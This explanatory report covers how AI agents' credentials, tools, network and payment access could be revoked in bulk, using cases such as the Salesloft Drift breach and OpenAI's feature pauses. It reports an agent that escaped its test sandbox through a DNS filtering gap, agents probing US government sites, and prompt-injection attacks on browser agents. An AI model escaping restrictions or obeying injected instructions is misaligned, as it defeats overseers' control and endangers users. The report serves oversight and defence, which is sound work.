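# Mass revocation of AI agents' tool, network and payment access

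## What access does an AI agent have, and what would revoking it mean?

An AI agent is an AI model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that the model can take actions (send an email, change a file, buy something) with little or no human approval of each step. Mass revocation is an emergency measure that withdraws the access of a large class of agents at once, across many users and companies. The agents lose access to email accounts, websites, company systems and bank accounts, but the models stay switched on, so people can still ask them questions. Several kinds of organisation each control part of this access. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made it a practical question who could revoke that access and how fast.

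### From model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a web page or spend money on its own. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the most popular definition of an agent is a model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that turns its text into actions and feeds the results back. A tool is any function an agent can call that reaches outside the model, such as a browser, a code runner, an email account or a payment service. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) summarises Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

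According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), the model emits text in a prescribed format that names an action, and the harness executes that action within the permissions the user has granted. The harness then adds the result to the model's input, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what the harness controls during this loop, including what the model sees, which tools it may call and when execution may stop.

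A model can act on the outside world only through software that somebody can change, which is why revocation is possible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's output as a proposal that the surrounding system still has to authorise. Whoever controls that system need not be the model's developer. OpenAI released the source code of the harness behind its own agent products in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's developer conference, so anyone can now run and alter a copy.

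### One booking, step by step

Suppose an employee has a two-day meeting in Lisbon next month. She tells an agent to book a flight and a hotel for under €900, put the trip in her calendar, and rebook if the fare drops. The harness runs on a machine that the agent's maker rents from a cloud provider.

To buy the flight, the harness first sends the model her request and a description of the available tools. The model writes a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool, such as "book_flight", and gives the flight number, the date and her name. The call has no outside effect until the harness acts on it. The harness checks whether her settings allow a purchase without asking her, then attaches a credential, a secret or signed object that proves a right of access. The model never needs to see the credential. The request then leaves the machine as egress (outgoing network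 traffic) and goes to the airline's booking server.

The airline is the counterparty, the organisation the agent is dealing with. Its server checks the credential and accepts the booking. The airline's payment processor sends the card details through the card network to the card issuer, the bank that supplied the card, and the issuer approves the charge. The banks usually settle the payment among themselves later. Meanwhile, the harness receives the confirmation number and adds it to the model's text, and the model writes its next call, to the calendar.

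A single request can set off many such passes. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the example of asking ChatGPT to help prepare for a meeting, which may require calls to a calendar, a chat service, an email account and a document store.

Many of these calls now use a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Without a shared format, developers have to build a separate connector for each pairing of an agent with a service. The airline can instead publish one small program, called an MCP server, that lists its tools and accepts calls from any agent that supports MCP. Anthropic donated MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. By then, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, according to *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025).

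The standard's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains that the current version requires requests over the web to carry the type of call and the name of the tool in their headers, the labels on the outside of a message. A gateway between the agent and the airline could therefore block "book_flight" and allow "search_flights" without opening the message itself.

### What the agent holds

The Lisbon agent has by now gathered several sorts of access, and they end in different ways.

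The harness sends an API key to the model's developer each time it requests text from the model. An API key is a long random string that works as a password for software. Anyone who has the key can use it, and a key with no expiry date works until somebody deletes it. Surapani and colleagues note that a service receiving an API key cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one, and they describe revocation of these keys as manual and irregular.

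The agent uses tokens to access email and calendar. When the employee clicked "allow" on a consent page, her email provider issued two tokens under OAuth, a widely used standard. The access token is sent with every request and expires quickly, often within an hour. The refresh token lasts far longer, and the harness uses it only to get a new access token when the old one expires. Cancelling the access token alone achieves very little, because the harness can get another. If only the refresh token is cancelled, the agent may keep working until the current access token expires. Tokens also carry scopes, which are labels such as "email.send" that limit what the holder may do. But as Surapani and colleagues point out, scopes don't record the task or the permitted recipient, so a token granted for writing to a hotel in Lisbon would also work for writing to anyone else.

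The hotel has no MCP server, so the agent books the room through the hotel's ordinary website, in a browser where the employee has already logged in. Its access is a browser session, a small piece of stored data that the website accepts as proof of her login. The agent's clicks may look like hers to the website. The agent pays with a payment credential, which is either her company card number or a substitute number with its own spending limit.

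The fare check is a scheduled task, not a credential. A server starts the agent at six every morning, whether or not anyone is at a keyboard. Commercial products already work this way. 凤凰网 describes always-on personal agents that OpenAI calls "dots", and coding tasks that continue in the cloud after the user has closed the laptop. If the email provider cancelled the agent's tokens but nobody removed the scheduled task, the agent would still start each morning and could use whatever access remained.

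### What mass revocation is, and two things it is not

The case for acting on a whole class of agents is that many of them run on the same few models. Stein (2026) warns in *How are AI agents used?* that a fault in one widely deployed model would carry over to every agent built on it. A single bad update could cause failures in many places at once.

Switching off the model would stop the Lisbon agent, since without text there are no tool calls. It would also end conversational use, which is how most people use these systems. In that use, the model only produces text or media for a person, who decides what to do with it. After a mass revocation, the employee could still ask which flight to take but would have to book it herself. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, writes that a model without tools lists the steps and "you become its hands". Granados means this as a complaint,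 but in an emergency this limitation would be the aim of revoking access.

Disabling one faulty agent is a much more ordinary job than mass revocation. The employer knows which agent it is, who owns it and what it can reach. Surapani and colleagues recommend giving every agent one of four states (registered, active, suspended or retired), so that a company can revoke an agent's authority without deleting the records of what it did. No such register covers thousands of companies. Even a single company may have unregistered agents, which Surapani and colleagues call shadow agents, running on shared keys or an employee's own permissions. A service that receives a request from one of these may get only a generic key to identify it.

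An order to cut off a class of agents has to define the class in terms that the recipients can recognise. "All agents running on model X" makes sense to the developer of model X, but an email provider may be unable to tell which agents it covers, because its records show which application received a token and not necessarily which model that application uses.

Mass revocation must stop agents from acting while still letting people converse with AI systems. This is hard because products do not divide neatly into those that act and those that converse. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that 60.3% of turns in Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, called at least one outside tool in the week before June 11, 2026, as did 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT. They call tool use an imperfect measure of agency, since some tool calls belong to plain conversations. A ban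 on all tools would therefore affect more than a fifth of ChatGPT turns, an unknown number of them harmless look-ups. Stein divides tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something external. A ban could perhaps be limited to the third kind, though a browser can both read a fare and buy the ticket.

### The levers

Each step of the booking depends on a different organisation, which could make that step fail. Here, a lever is a technical or legal means of cutting agents off, and a lever holder is an organisation that can use one.

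| Lever | Who holds it | What the holder does | Where the Lisbon booking fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that supplies the model, or the maker of the harness | Turns off tool calls or the whole agent feature | The model writes no call to book the flight, or the harness does not execute it |
| Identity system | The email and calendar provider, the employer's login system, any service that issued a key | Cancels keys, tokens and sessions | The harness has no valid credential to attach |
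| Network | The cloud provider that hosts the agent, or the employer's network team | Blocks egress | The request never reaches the airline |
| Counterparty | The airline and the hotel's website | Refuses requests that it recognises as coming from agents | The airline's server rejects the booking |
| Payment | The card issuer, the card network or the payment processor | Declines the charge or freezes the card | The airline receives no payment |

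These ways of revoking access are not interchangeable. Freezing the card prevents the ticket purchase, but the agent can still send email in the employee's name. If her email provider cancels its tokens, the hotel's website will still accept the browser session, because a different company issued it. Blocking the machine's outbound network traffic stops nearly everything the harness attempts from there, including its requests to the model unless the block exempts them. The developer can intervene earliest in the sequence and without cooperation from airlines or banks, but only against agents that use its model or software.

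### How many agents there are to revoke

Benaich (2026) cautions in *AI adoption in 2026* that AI adoption has no single rate, because surveys, payment records and financial returns measure different things. The same applies to agents, for which the available figures count users, companies, downloads or calls.

OpenAI's user numbers give the best sense of how fast agent use is growing. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June 2026, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). In July, Codex and the newly launched ChatGPT Work, which carries out multi-step office tasks, passed a combined 10 million, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reported. By the end of September they had over 35 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is still only about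 3% of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) claims overall.

Businesses depend on agents far more than individuals do. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active users on personal plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days, against 17.3% of users on organisational plans. Among the organisational users, Codex produced 63.3% of all output across the two products, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models process. These figures predate ChatGPT Work, so the personal share has probably risen, but they suggest that a cut-off in mid-2026 would have seriously disrupted companies and left most private users unaffected.

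Mass revocation would affect large companies most. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said their employer was scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey covered 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, but it does not show how many agents each employer runs.

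The best evidence on what agents can do is Stein's study of 177,436 publicly available MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, the share of downloads going to tools that change something outside the model, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65%. Stein could not observe whether anyone used the tools after downloading them. Software work accounted for 90% of downloads, so the usual agent edits code, unlike the Lisbon agent. *Agentic Much?* (2026) put the adoption of coding agents on GitHub, the code-hosting site, at between 22% and 29% in February 2026. Financial transactions are a much smaller field, but Stein singles them out as fast-growing and potentially high-stakes.

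Traffic has grown faster than the number of users. Soria Parra counted 97 million monthly downloads of developer kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in December 2025, and the MCP project reported close to half a billion by late July 2026. Downloads overstate the number of agents, since an automated build can fetch the same package many times a day. Calls are a closer measure of activity, and the Agentic AI Foundation reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, having more than doubled within the month. At that rate, a company's spring list of connected services would have been of little use by September.

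## Can AI developers switch off agent features in products already in use?

Developers can switch off agent features in products that run on their own servers. They have done so several times, in one case about a week after users noticed a fault, and the chatbots kept working without the features. Each withdrawal covered only one company's feature, which is far less than a mass revocation would need. Developers do not have this control over models that people have downloaded.

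### The developer's switches

The simplest switch is a server-side flag, a setting on the developer's machines that the product checks before it offers a feature. With the browsing flag off, the developer's software leaves the browser out of the tools it describes to the model and ignores any browsing call the model writes anyway. Users don't have to update the app. The same method works for code execution, where the product runs programs the model has written, and for connectors, which link a chatbot to outside accounts such as email. Users can continue the conversation and paste in text, but the model can answer only from its training data and what they give it. The employee planning her Lisbon trip could ask which district to stay in, but would get no current room prices.

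Businesses that build their own agents usually reach the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Their harness sends descriptions of its tools, called tool definitions, with each request. The AI developer could reject every request that contains tool definitions, so that the customer's program gets an error, or remove the definitions and let the model reply in text. Removing them would probably keep more conversational products working, because many ordinary chatbots also send tool definitions, for example to look up an order. Either way, the customer can still get text from the model. A determined customer could tell it to write its actions as plain text and adapt the harness to read them, so both methods mainly stop unmodified software.

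Some agents run entirely on the developer's machines. OpenAI's Operator, released to some American subscribers in January 2025, used its own browser, according to the company's *Introducing Operator* (2025). Its successor, ChatGPT agent, also has a built-in virtual browser. A developer can stop such an agent mid-task by shutting down the machine it runs on. *Elevated Error Rates on ChatGPT Agent* (2025), an August notice on OpenAI's status page, reported a fault in that service alone, which is some evidence that OpenAI could shut down the agent without disrupting ordinary chat. Users would still have the chatbot, but anything the agent had already done would remain, so a task might be left unfinished, for example with a flight booked but no hotel.

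Revoking a customer's API key disables much more, because every request needs the key. The customer loses plain text as well as tool use. If a travel company's help desk and its booking agent share a key, both stop. People who use the developer's own chatbot are unaffected. Key revocation is therefore a reasonable response to one abusive customer, but a poor way to stop a whole class of agents if the aim is to preserve conversation.

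Finally, the developer can block a particular third-party harness. The developer has to recognise the harness first, perhaps by how it logs in or by the standard instructions it sends, and a harness that imitates the official app may get through. Users can still use the developer's own apps, and they can connect the harness to another company's model.

None of these switches takes the model itself off the market, as the US government made Anthropic do with two models in June 2026.

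### Features withdrawn in a hurry

The clearest precedent is from July 2023, when OpenAI disabled Browse with Bing, a test feature that let paying ChatGPT subscribers have the model read current web pages. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing temporarily disabled* reports that OpenAI turned it off on July 3, about a week after users noticed that it could return paywalled articles. OpenAI said the tool might provide a page's full text if a user asked for it, and promised to relaunch it "soon", Digital Trends reported. There is no sign that subscribers were warned. ChatGPT stayed available but fell back on training data from 2021 or earlier. Losing the feature caused little disruption, because it only read pages and nobody's purchases or overnight jobs depended on it.

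A security flaw prompted a similar withdrawal at Perplexity, which makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. In November 2025, a disclosure showed that an MCP interface in Comet gave system-level access to the user's computer without explicit permission. According to aicentral, Perplexity then silently disabled the interface. Comet runs on users' own machines, so a developer can evidently disable features in installed software too, at least while that software still takes updates or settings from the company. But outsiders would find a silent change hard to verify, and in an emergency a government or bank would want to confirm that the feature was off and when it was disabled.

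Developers sometimes restrict a feature that has a security weakness instead of withdrawing it. OpenAI's Atlas browser was open to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page for the agent to follow. Fortune reported in December 2025 that OpenAI offered a "logged out mode", in which the agent worked without the user's passwords, and a "Watch mode", in which the user had to confirm sensitive actions such as sending a message or making a payment. OpenAI may have been more willing to withdraw browsing in 2023 because it expected to fix the paywall fault and bring the feature back. Prompt injection threatens any agent that reads untrusted pages, so a company that withdrew its browser agent until the problem was solved might have to keep it offline for a long time.

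The largest withdrawals of tool use so far took place inside OpenAI. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, the company paused "tool enabled" inference (running a trained model) with its frontier models, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). This pause separated a model's text from its actions, much as a mass revocation would.

OpenAI carried out another shutdown on September 25, stopping training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its newest models. The Chinese news site 千龙网 reported that the shutdown was triggered by an agent that had bypassed its network restrictions in a test environment five days earlier. The agent, which was supposed to be looking up information, reached a public chatbot outside the environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm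 within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

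These pauses show that a leading developer will cut off its own most capable agents at short notice, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would cut off its customers' agents. 千龙网 noted that ChatGPT and the public API kept running normally in September, so no paying business lost a service.

### Retirements and price changes

Companies have also retired other agent features on a schedule, for commercial reasons. ChatGPT plugins, which let outside companies connect their services to the chatbot, launched in March 2023. Gizmodo reported that developers, including Expedia and Instacart, built thousands of them. OpenAI took plugins off ChatGPT's home screen that November and then closed them in two steps. From March 19, 2024, users could not install plugins or start new conversations with them, but existing conversations could continue until April 9, according to a post on OpenAI's forum,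 *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. OpenAI considered plugins redundant because GPTs, its customisable versions of ChatGPT, could do everything plugins did, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*.

Closing in two steps is considerate to customers, but an emergency cut-off could not work this way, because three weeks' grace for existing sessions would let agents that are already running continue.

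OpenAI also retired Operator. On July 17, 2025, it moved Operator's functions into ChatGPT agent and said that the separate Operator site would close within weeks. Atlas followed a year later. MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reported a target date of August 9, 2026, about a month after the announcement. By then OpenAI had a new desktop app with browser features and a plugin for Chrome, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser*. In all three retirements, users could get much the same abilities from another OpenAI product, so the closures provide little evidence of how people would cope without any agent.

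Anthropic's dispute with users of OpenClaw, an open-source harness, comes closer to a cut-off. Until April 2026, subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans could run OpenClaw on their plan's usage allowance. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic ended this on April 4 and said it would extend the rule to all third-party harnesses within weeks. The cause was capacity, since an agent that runs all day uses far more computing than a flat subscription covers. Subscribers could still use Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* reports that they could also keep using OpenClaw if they bought extra usage or switched to an API key, and that Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

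Anthropic gave short notice: a subscriber writing in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* received its email on a Saturday, apparently the day the rule took effect, though the change had been "on the radar for a while". Keeping the assistant running would have cost that subscriber $25 to $50 a day. In May, Anthropic allowed outside harnesses on its paid plans again, with a separate monthly credit to pay for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

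Although this was a pricing decision, it suggests that a developer can tell outside harnesses from its own apps across a large subscriber base, at least well enough to bill for them. That might not hold if users tried to evade detection. They had little reason to try in April, because anyone willing to pay could keep using outside harnesses.

### What developers have planned for

The idea of restricting a model after its release without shutting it down goes back at least to *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The paper sorts the options into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, restricting its capabilities or features, restricting what it may be used for, and shutting it down.

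Two entries in their list come very close to switching off agent features. "Autonomy limits" can stop a model from executing tasks while it still responds to queries. "Tool use limits" restrict its function calls, web browsing and use of other companies' APIs. A milder option caps the number of function calls a model can make in a given time, which would slow agents without stopping them.

O'Brien and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case. A company raises its limit on prompts per hour, which makes home-made agents usable. It then emerges that people are using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies. It lifts the restriction several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding further controls.

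The exemption requires the company to know in advance which customers could not safely lose the service, and O'Brien and colleagues want it to arrange fallback systems for them beforehand. They also recommend contracts that allow the developer to impose restrictions, clear decision-making authority, and automatic triggers for failures that develop too fast for people to meet and decide. A year later, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) discussed the scheme and stressed that it needs set thresholds and continuous monitoring.

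Their main worry was commercial. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. A developer whose model is built into other companies' products has much more to lose, and if it acts alone, its customers may move to a less cautious competitor. That problem has grown since 2023. Johnston and colleagues reported that in mid-2026 Codex produced most of the output of OpenAI's business users, so switching it off would now interrupt a lot of paid work.

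OpenAI's current safety commitments deal mainly with models. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a "Critical" model requires safeguards even during development. A group of senior staff makes recommendations and leadership decides. The framework also covers agents, since AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists it as the one that applies to that product. But its rules govern whether OpenAI may develop or release a model, and set no trigger or deadline for removing browsing or code execution from a product that people already use.

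In August 2026 the company had to apply the stricter rule because it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had Critical cyber capabilities. It slowed development and paused internal activities that did not meet tighter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework made the company act, but again on its own staff's work and before release.

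### Where the developer's reach ends

Suppose the maker of the Lisbon agent buys its model through a cloud company rather than from the developer. The cloud company may run its own copy of the model, check its own keys and keep its own customer records. A flag on the developer's servers would then have no effect on that agent. If three clouds sell the model, three more companies have to act, and an agent maker with accounts at several of them can move to whichever acts last. O'Brien and colleagues addressed a version of this problem in 2023, when they urged developers to be careful with partners that have access to a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make the model work) and to ensure that partner companies and computing providers adopt the same procedures.

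There may be no one who can switch off agent features in an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. A company that hosts such a model for others could still refuse its customers' tool calls, but it can't control private copies. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their scheme because they considered the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for those models.

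How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general capability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

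Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. Both measures cover general capability, so the gap for long agent tasks could be longer or shorter. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than any closed model that the public could use in August 2026, when millions of people were already running agents. If the large developers switched off their agent features, most users would probably have no replacement, because running a model this large takes expensive hardware. A company or criminal group with that hardware could connect its existing harness to an open model and lose about three months of progress.

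Open-weight models limit how long a developer can hold back a dangerous new ability. Raschka found that several flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind the best closed models when they came out. If that pattern continues, a developer that disables an agent feature because its latest model is too capable will have a few months before people can download a model of similar general ability.

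## How are agents' credentials revoked, and who can do it in bulk?

An email provider can cancel an agent's credentials whichever model the agent runs on, including a private copy of an open-weight model. Identity providers, software platforms, code hosts and employers can also cancel credentials in bulk, but only for the accounts they control. How soon an agent stops depends on how each service checks its token. Agents that use their owner's login are the hardest to cut off, because cancelling the login also locks out the owner.

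### How a service checks a token

When the Lisbon agent adds the trip to the calendar, the calendar service must check whether the agent's access token is still valid. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two ways to do this.

In one design, the token is only a reference number. Each time the agent presents the token, the calendar service sends it to the issuer (the server that created it), which looks up what the token permits. The issuer revokes the token by changing its own record, and the agent's next request fails.

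In the other design, the token itself contains the permissions and an expiry time, and the issuer signs it cryptographically. The calendar service can check the signature without contacting the issuer, but the signature proves only that the issuer once granted the access. As API Evangelist (2026) explains, a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the token until it expires, even after an administrator has disabled the account.

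Faster revocation costs more traffic. Suppose an agent makes 600 calls an hour:

| How the service checks | Requests to the issuer per hour | How long the token can work after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the issuer on every call | 600 | Until the next call |
| Accepts a signed token that lasts an hour | 1 | Up to 60 minutes |
| Accepts a signed token that lasts five minutes | 12 | Up to 5 minutes |

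If a million agents each made ten calls a minute, checking every call with the issuers would mean about 167,000 requests a second. Using five-minute tokens instead would reduce that to about 3,300. The short token is a reasonable compromise, though each agent could still make up to 50 calls after revocation, before its token expired.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a system, in private pilots, that checks a kill switch before every action, so revocation takes effect on the agent's next attempt. The check must be very fast because every request waits for it. If the checking system fails, it refuses every request, so an outage also stops legitimate work. Some companies may accept these drawbacks to revoke access faster. The paper does not report measured results.

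Neither design cancels work that a service has already queued. They also don't help with a crypto wallet's signing key, which has no issuer to revoke it.

### Standards for cancelling tokens

The 2013 standard gives an application a uniform way to tell an issuer that it no longer needs a token, for example because the user has uninstalled the application. The standard requires issuers to be able to cancel refresh tokens and recommends that they also be able to cancel access tokens. A cancellation may reach some servers later than others.

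This procedure is of little use for mass revocation because each request names a single token, and the issuer accepts it only from the application that received that token. A government or a bank could not use it to revoke the tokens of somebody else's agent. Issuers may revoke tokens on their own initiative to counter a threat, so a mass revocation would have to go through their internal controls.

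A newer proposal, *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), would let an employer's login system or a security tool send a service one request to cancel all of a user's tokens. The service would have to cancel the refresh tokens and make the user log in again. Cancelling access tokens would be optional, because some services that use signed tokens have no practical way to do it. A success reply would mean only that the process had begun. The February 2026 text was a draft, due to expire that August unless somebody renewed it.

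The request in Parecki's draft names a person, not an agent, so it would log that person out on all their devices along with their agent. Because an attacker could abuse such a request to lock people out, Parecki recommends that each login system be able to revoke access only for its own users. This sensible precaution means that no single organisation could send the request for everybody.

Two related standards, the Shared Signals Framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), let one company tell another about a revocation by sending a signed notice of a security event, such as the end of a user's session. A service that accepts signed tokens can then refuse one before it expires. This takes far fewer messages than checking with the issuer on every call, because the issuer sends a notice only when something changes.

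The notice still has to reach every machine that enforces it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* with eight gateways, which are programs that allow or refuse agents' tool calls. Two receivers accepted and stored the notices, and each passed them on to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. Those four gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in the whole test, although the sender's records showed successful delivery.

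The researchers repeated the test with a live agent that chose its own calls. When delivery worked, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made after the revocation. When delivery was faulty, they allowed 344 calls, which made 145 changes to files and databases. The researchers caused the fault deliberately, so the test does not show how often such faults occur. It suggests that an official who orders a cut-off should ask for evidence of refused calls rather than rely on a delivery receipt.

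### Who can revoke in bulk

Okta is an identity provider, meaning it runs the login system that a company's staff and agents use to reach other services. Its documentation describes its kill switch for AI agents as a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. Once all three are disabled, the agent cannot get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them separately. Okta advises customers who need a near-real-time response to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure for staff to follow.

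That is enough for one faulty agent, but a company with 300 agents could have to take up to 900 separate actions unless it had automated them.

Code hosts matter especially because most agent tools are for software work. In August 2026 GitHub began letting a customer's administrators revoke all credentials of one type across an organisation, as its *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* explains. Its earlier emergency controls covered all of a user's credentials at once. An administrator can now cancel the tokens that outside applications hold without revoking the SSH keys that engineers use to connect from their own machines. Human programmers could then keep working while agents are cut off.

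You can't tell from a credential's type whether an AI agent is using it. A coding agent on an engineer's laptop may use the engineer's SSH key, while an application token may belong to a program with no AI in it.

CrowdStrike, a security company, released an AI Kill Switch in November 2026. According to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* (2026), an administrator uses it to block an agent from reaching its model, so the software keeps running but cannot act. This does not cancel the agent's credentials, so another program with a copy could still use them.

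Vendors also make claims about speed that are hard to check. CrowdStrike says in a press release that another of its products will revoke an agent's access "before damage is done". Doing so depends on detecting the misuse before the agent's next harmful call. SiliconANGLE reports that CrowdStrike's identity provider for agents keeps credentials away from the agent and arranges a short-lived token for each task. A company could therefore cut an agent off by refusing it the next token.

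Most companies would still depend on somebody noticing the problem. In a January Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, cited by PYMNTS, only 11% of organisations automatically blocked an agent that overstepped its limits, and 65% had had an incident involving an agent in the past year.

### The Salesloft Drift case

The nearest precedent for a mass revocation took place in August 2025. It involved Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads. Drift's maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected the chatbot to each client company's Salesforce account, where the company keeps its customer records. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, later entered Drift's cloud systems, and took the tokens.

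*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the stolen credentials to copy data from Salesforce accounts from August 8 until at least August 18. The intruder mainly wanted to find more credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys. Larsen, an analyst at Google, told Cybersecurity Dive that over 700 organisations were potentially affected.

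On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Customers' administrators had to log in again to restore the connection. According to Krebs on Security (2025), that day's notice mentioned a security issue but did not indicate that anyone had already stolen the tokens.

The revocation was too narrow. Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, according to CyberScoop, and Krebs on Security reported that the intruder had stolen tokens for services including Slack, Google Workspace and OpenAI. On August 28 Google confirmed that the intruder had also read email in a very small number of Workspace accounts. Google revoked the tokens involved and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace.

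Salesloft eventually made the stolen OAuth tokens useless by changing the keys Drift used to identify itself to other services. It could not do the same for API keys that customers had set up themselves, so those customers had to revoke the keys in each outside service.

Meanwhile, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* on August 27 that it had disabled the Drift connection. On August 28 it announced that it had disabled the connections of all Salesloft products as a precaution, including Salesloft's main sales platform, where investigators had found no evidence of malicious activity.

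The main platform's connection to Salesforce returned on September 7, according to Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), but Salesloft's staff had to reconcile each customer's data before turning synchronisation back on. Salesloft closed the incident on October 29. Drift was offline from September 5 to September 16, so the chatbot disappeared from customers' websites. Salesforce kept Drift disabled until further notice even after the main platform was reconnected, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

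During the ten days without Salesforce, sales staff could still send emails, make calls and book meetings through Salesloft. Salesloft could not record this work in Salesforce or import new contacts from it, and sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Salesloft's AI agents kept running on the data they last copied from Salesforce. An agent cut off from one service can therefore keep working in others with old information.

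Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the incident. On August 17 the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in a little over three minutes. The revocation came three days later, and Cloudflare learned only on August 23 that the theft had affected it. Starting on August 25, it disabled the Drift account, disconnected all outside services from Salesforce and reconnected them one by one with new secrets. It also found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them.

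Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens for all customers within a day of deciding to act, after a delay of 12 days from the first known theft. A mass revocation of agents would be harder. Every token in the Drift case belonged to one named application, so Salesforce could easily identify them, but an order against all agents would cover many applications, some of them unknown to the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, warns that the sign-up method MCP had used created large numbers of anonymous applications, because it let any program register and obtain credentials.

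### When agents authorise other agents

A delegation chain forms when a person authorises an agent, which then authorises other agents or services. South notes that these chains lack a clear mechanism for narrowing permissions at each step. The chains also make revocation harder, because somebody has to decide what happens to the agents further along.

Suppose an employer authorises agent A to handle travel and agent B to handle expenses. Both send receipts to a shared document agent, C, which passes foreign-language receipts to a translation agent, D. The links are:

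- employer → A and employer → B
- A → C and B → C
- C → D

The employer withdraws A's permission to use C. If the software revokes everything below that link, C and D both stop. The expenses work fails too, even though B's permission to use C is still valid.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more exact rule: an agent loses its authority only if every path to it from the employer ran through the withdrawn link. If *G* is the whole graph, *e* the withdrawn link and reach(*G*) the set of agents that the employer's authority reaches, the agents to stop are

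reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

where the backslash means "except those in". Before the change, the employer's authority reaches A, B, C and D. Without the link from A to C it still reaches all four, because C is available through B. The difference is empty, so no agent should stop.

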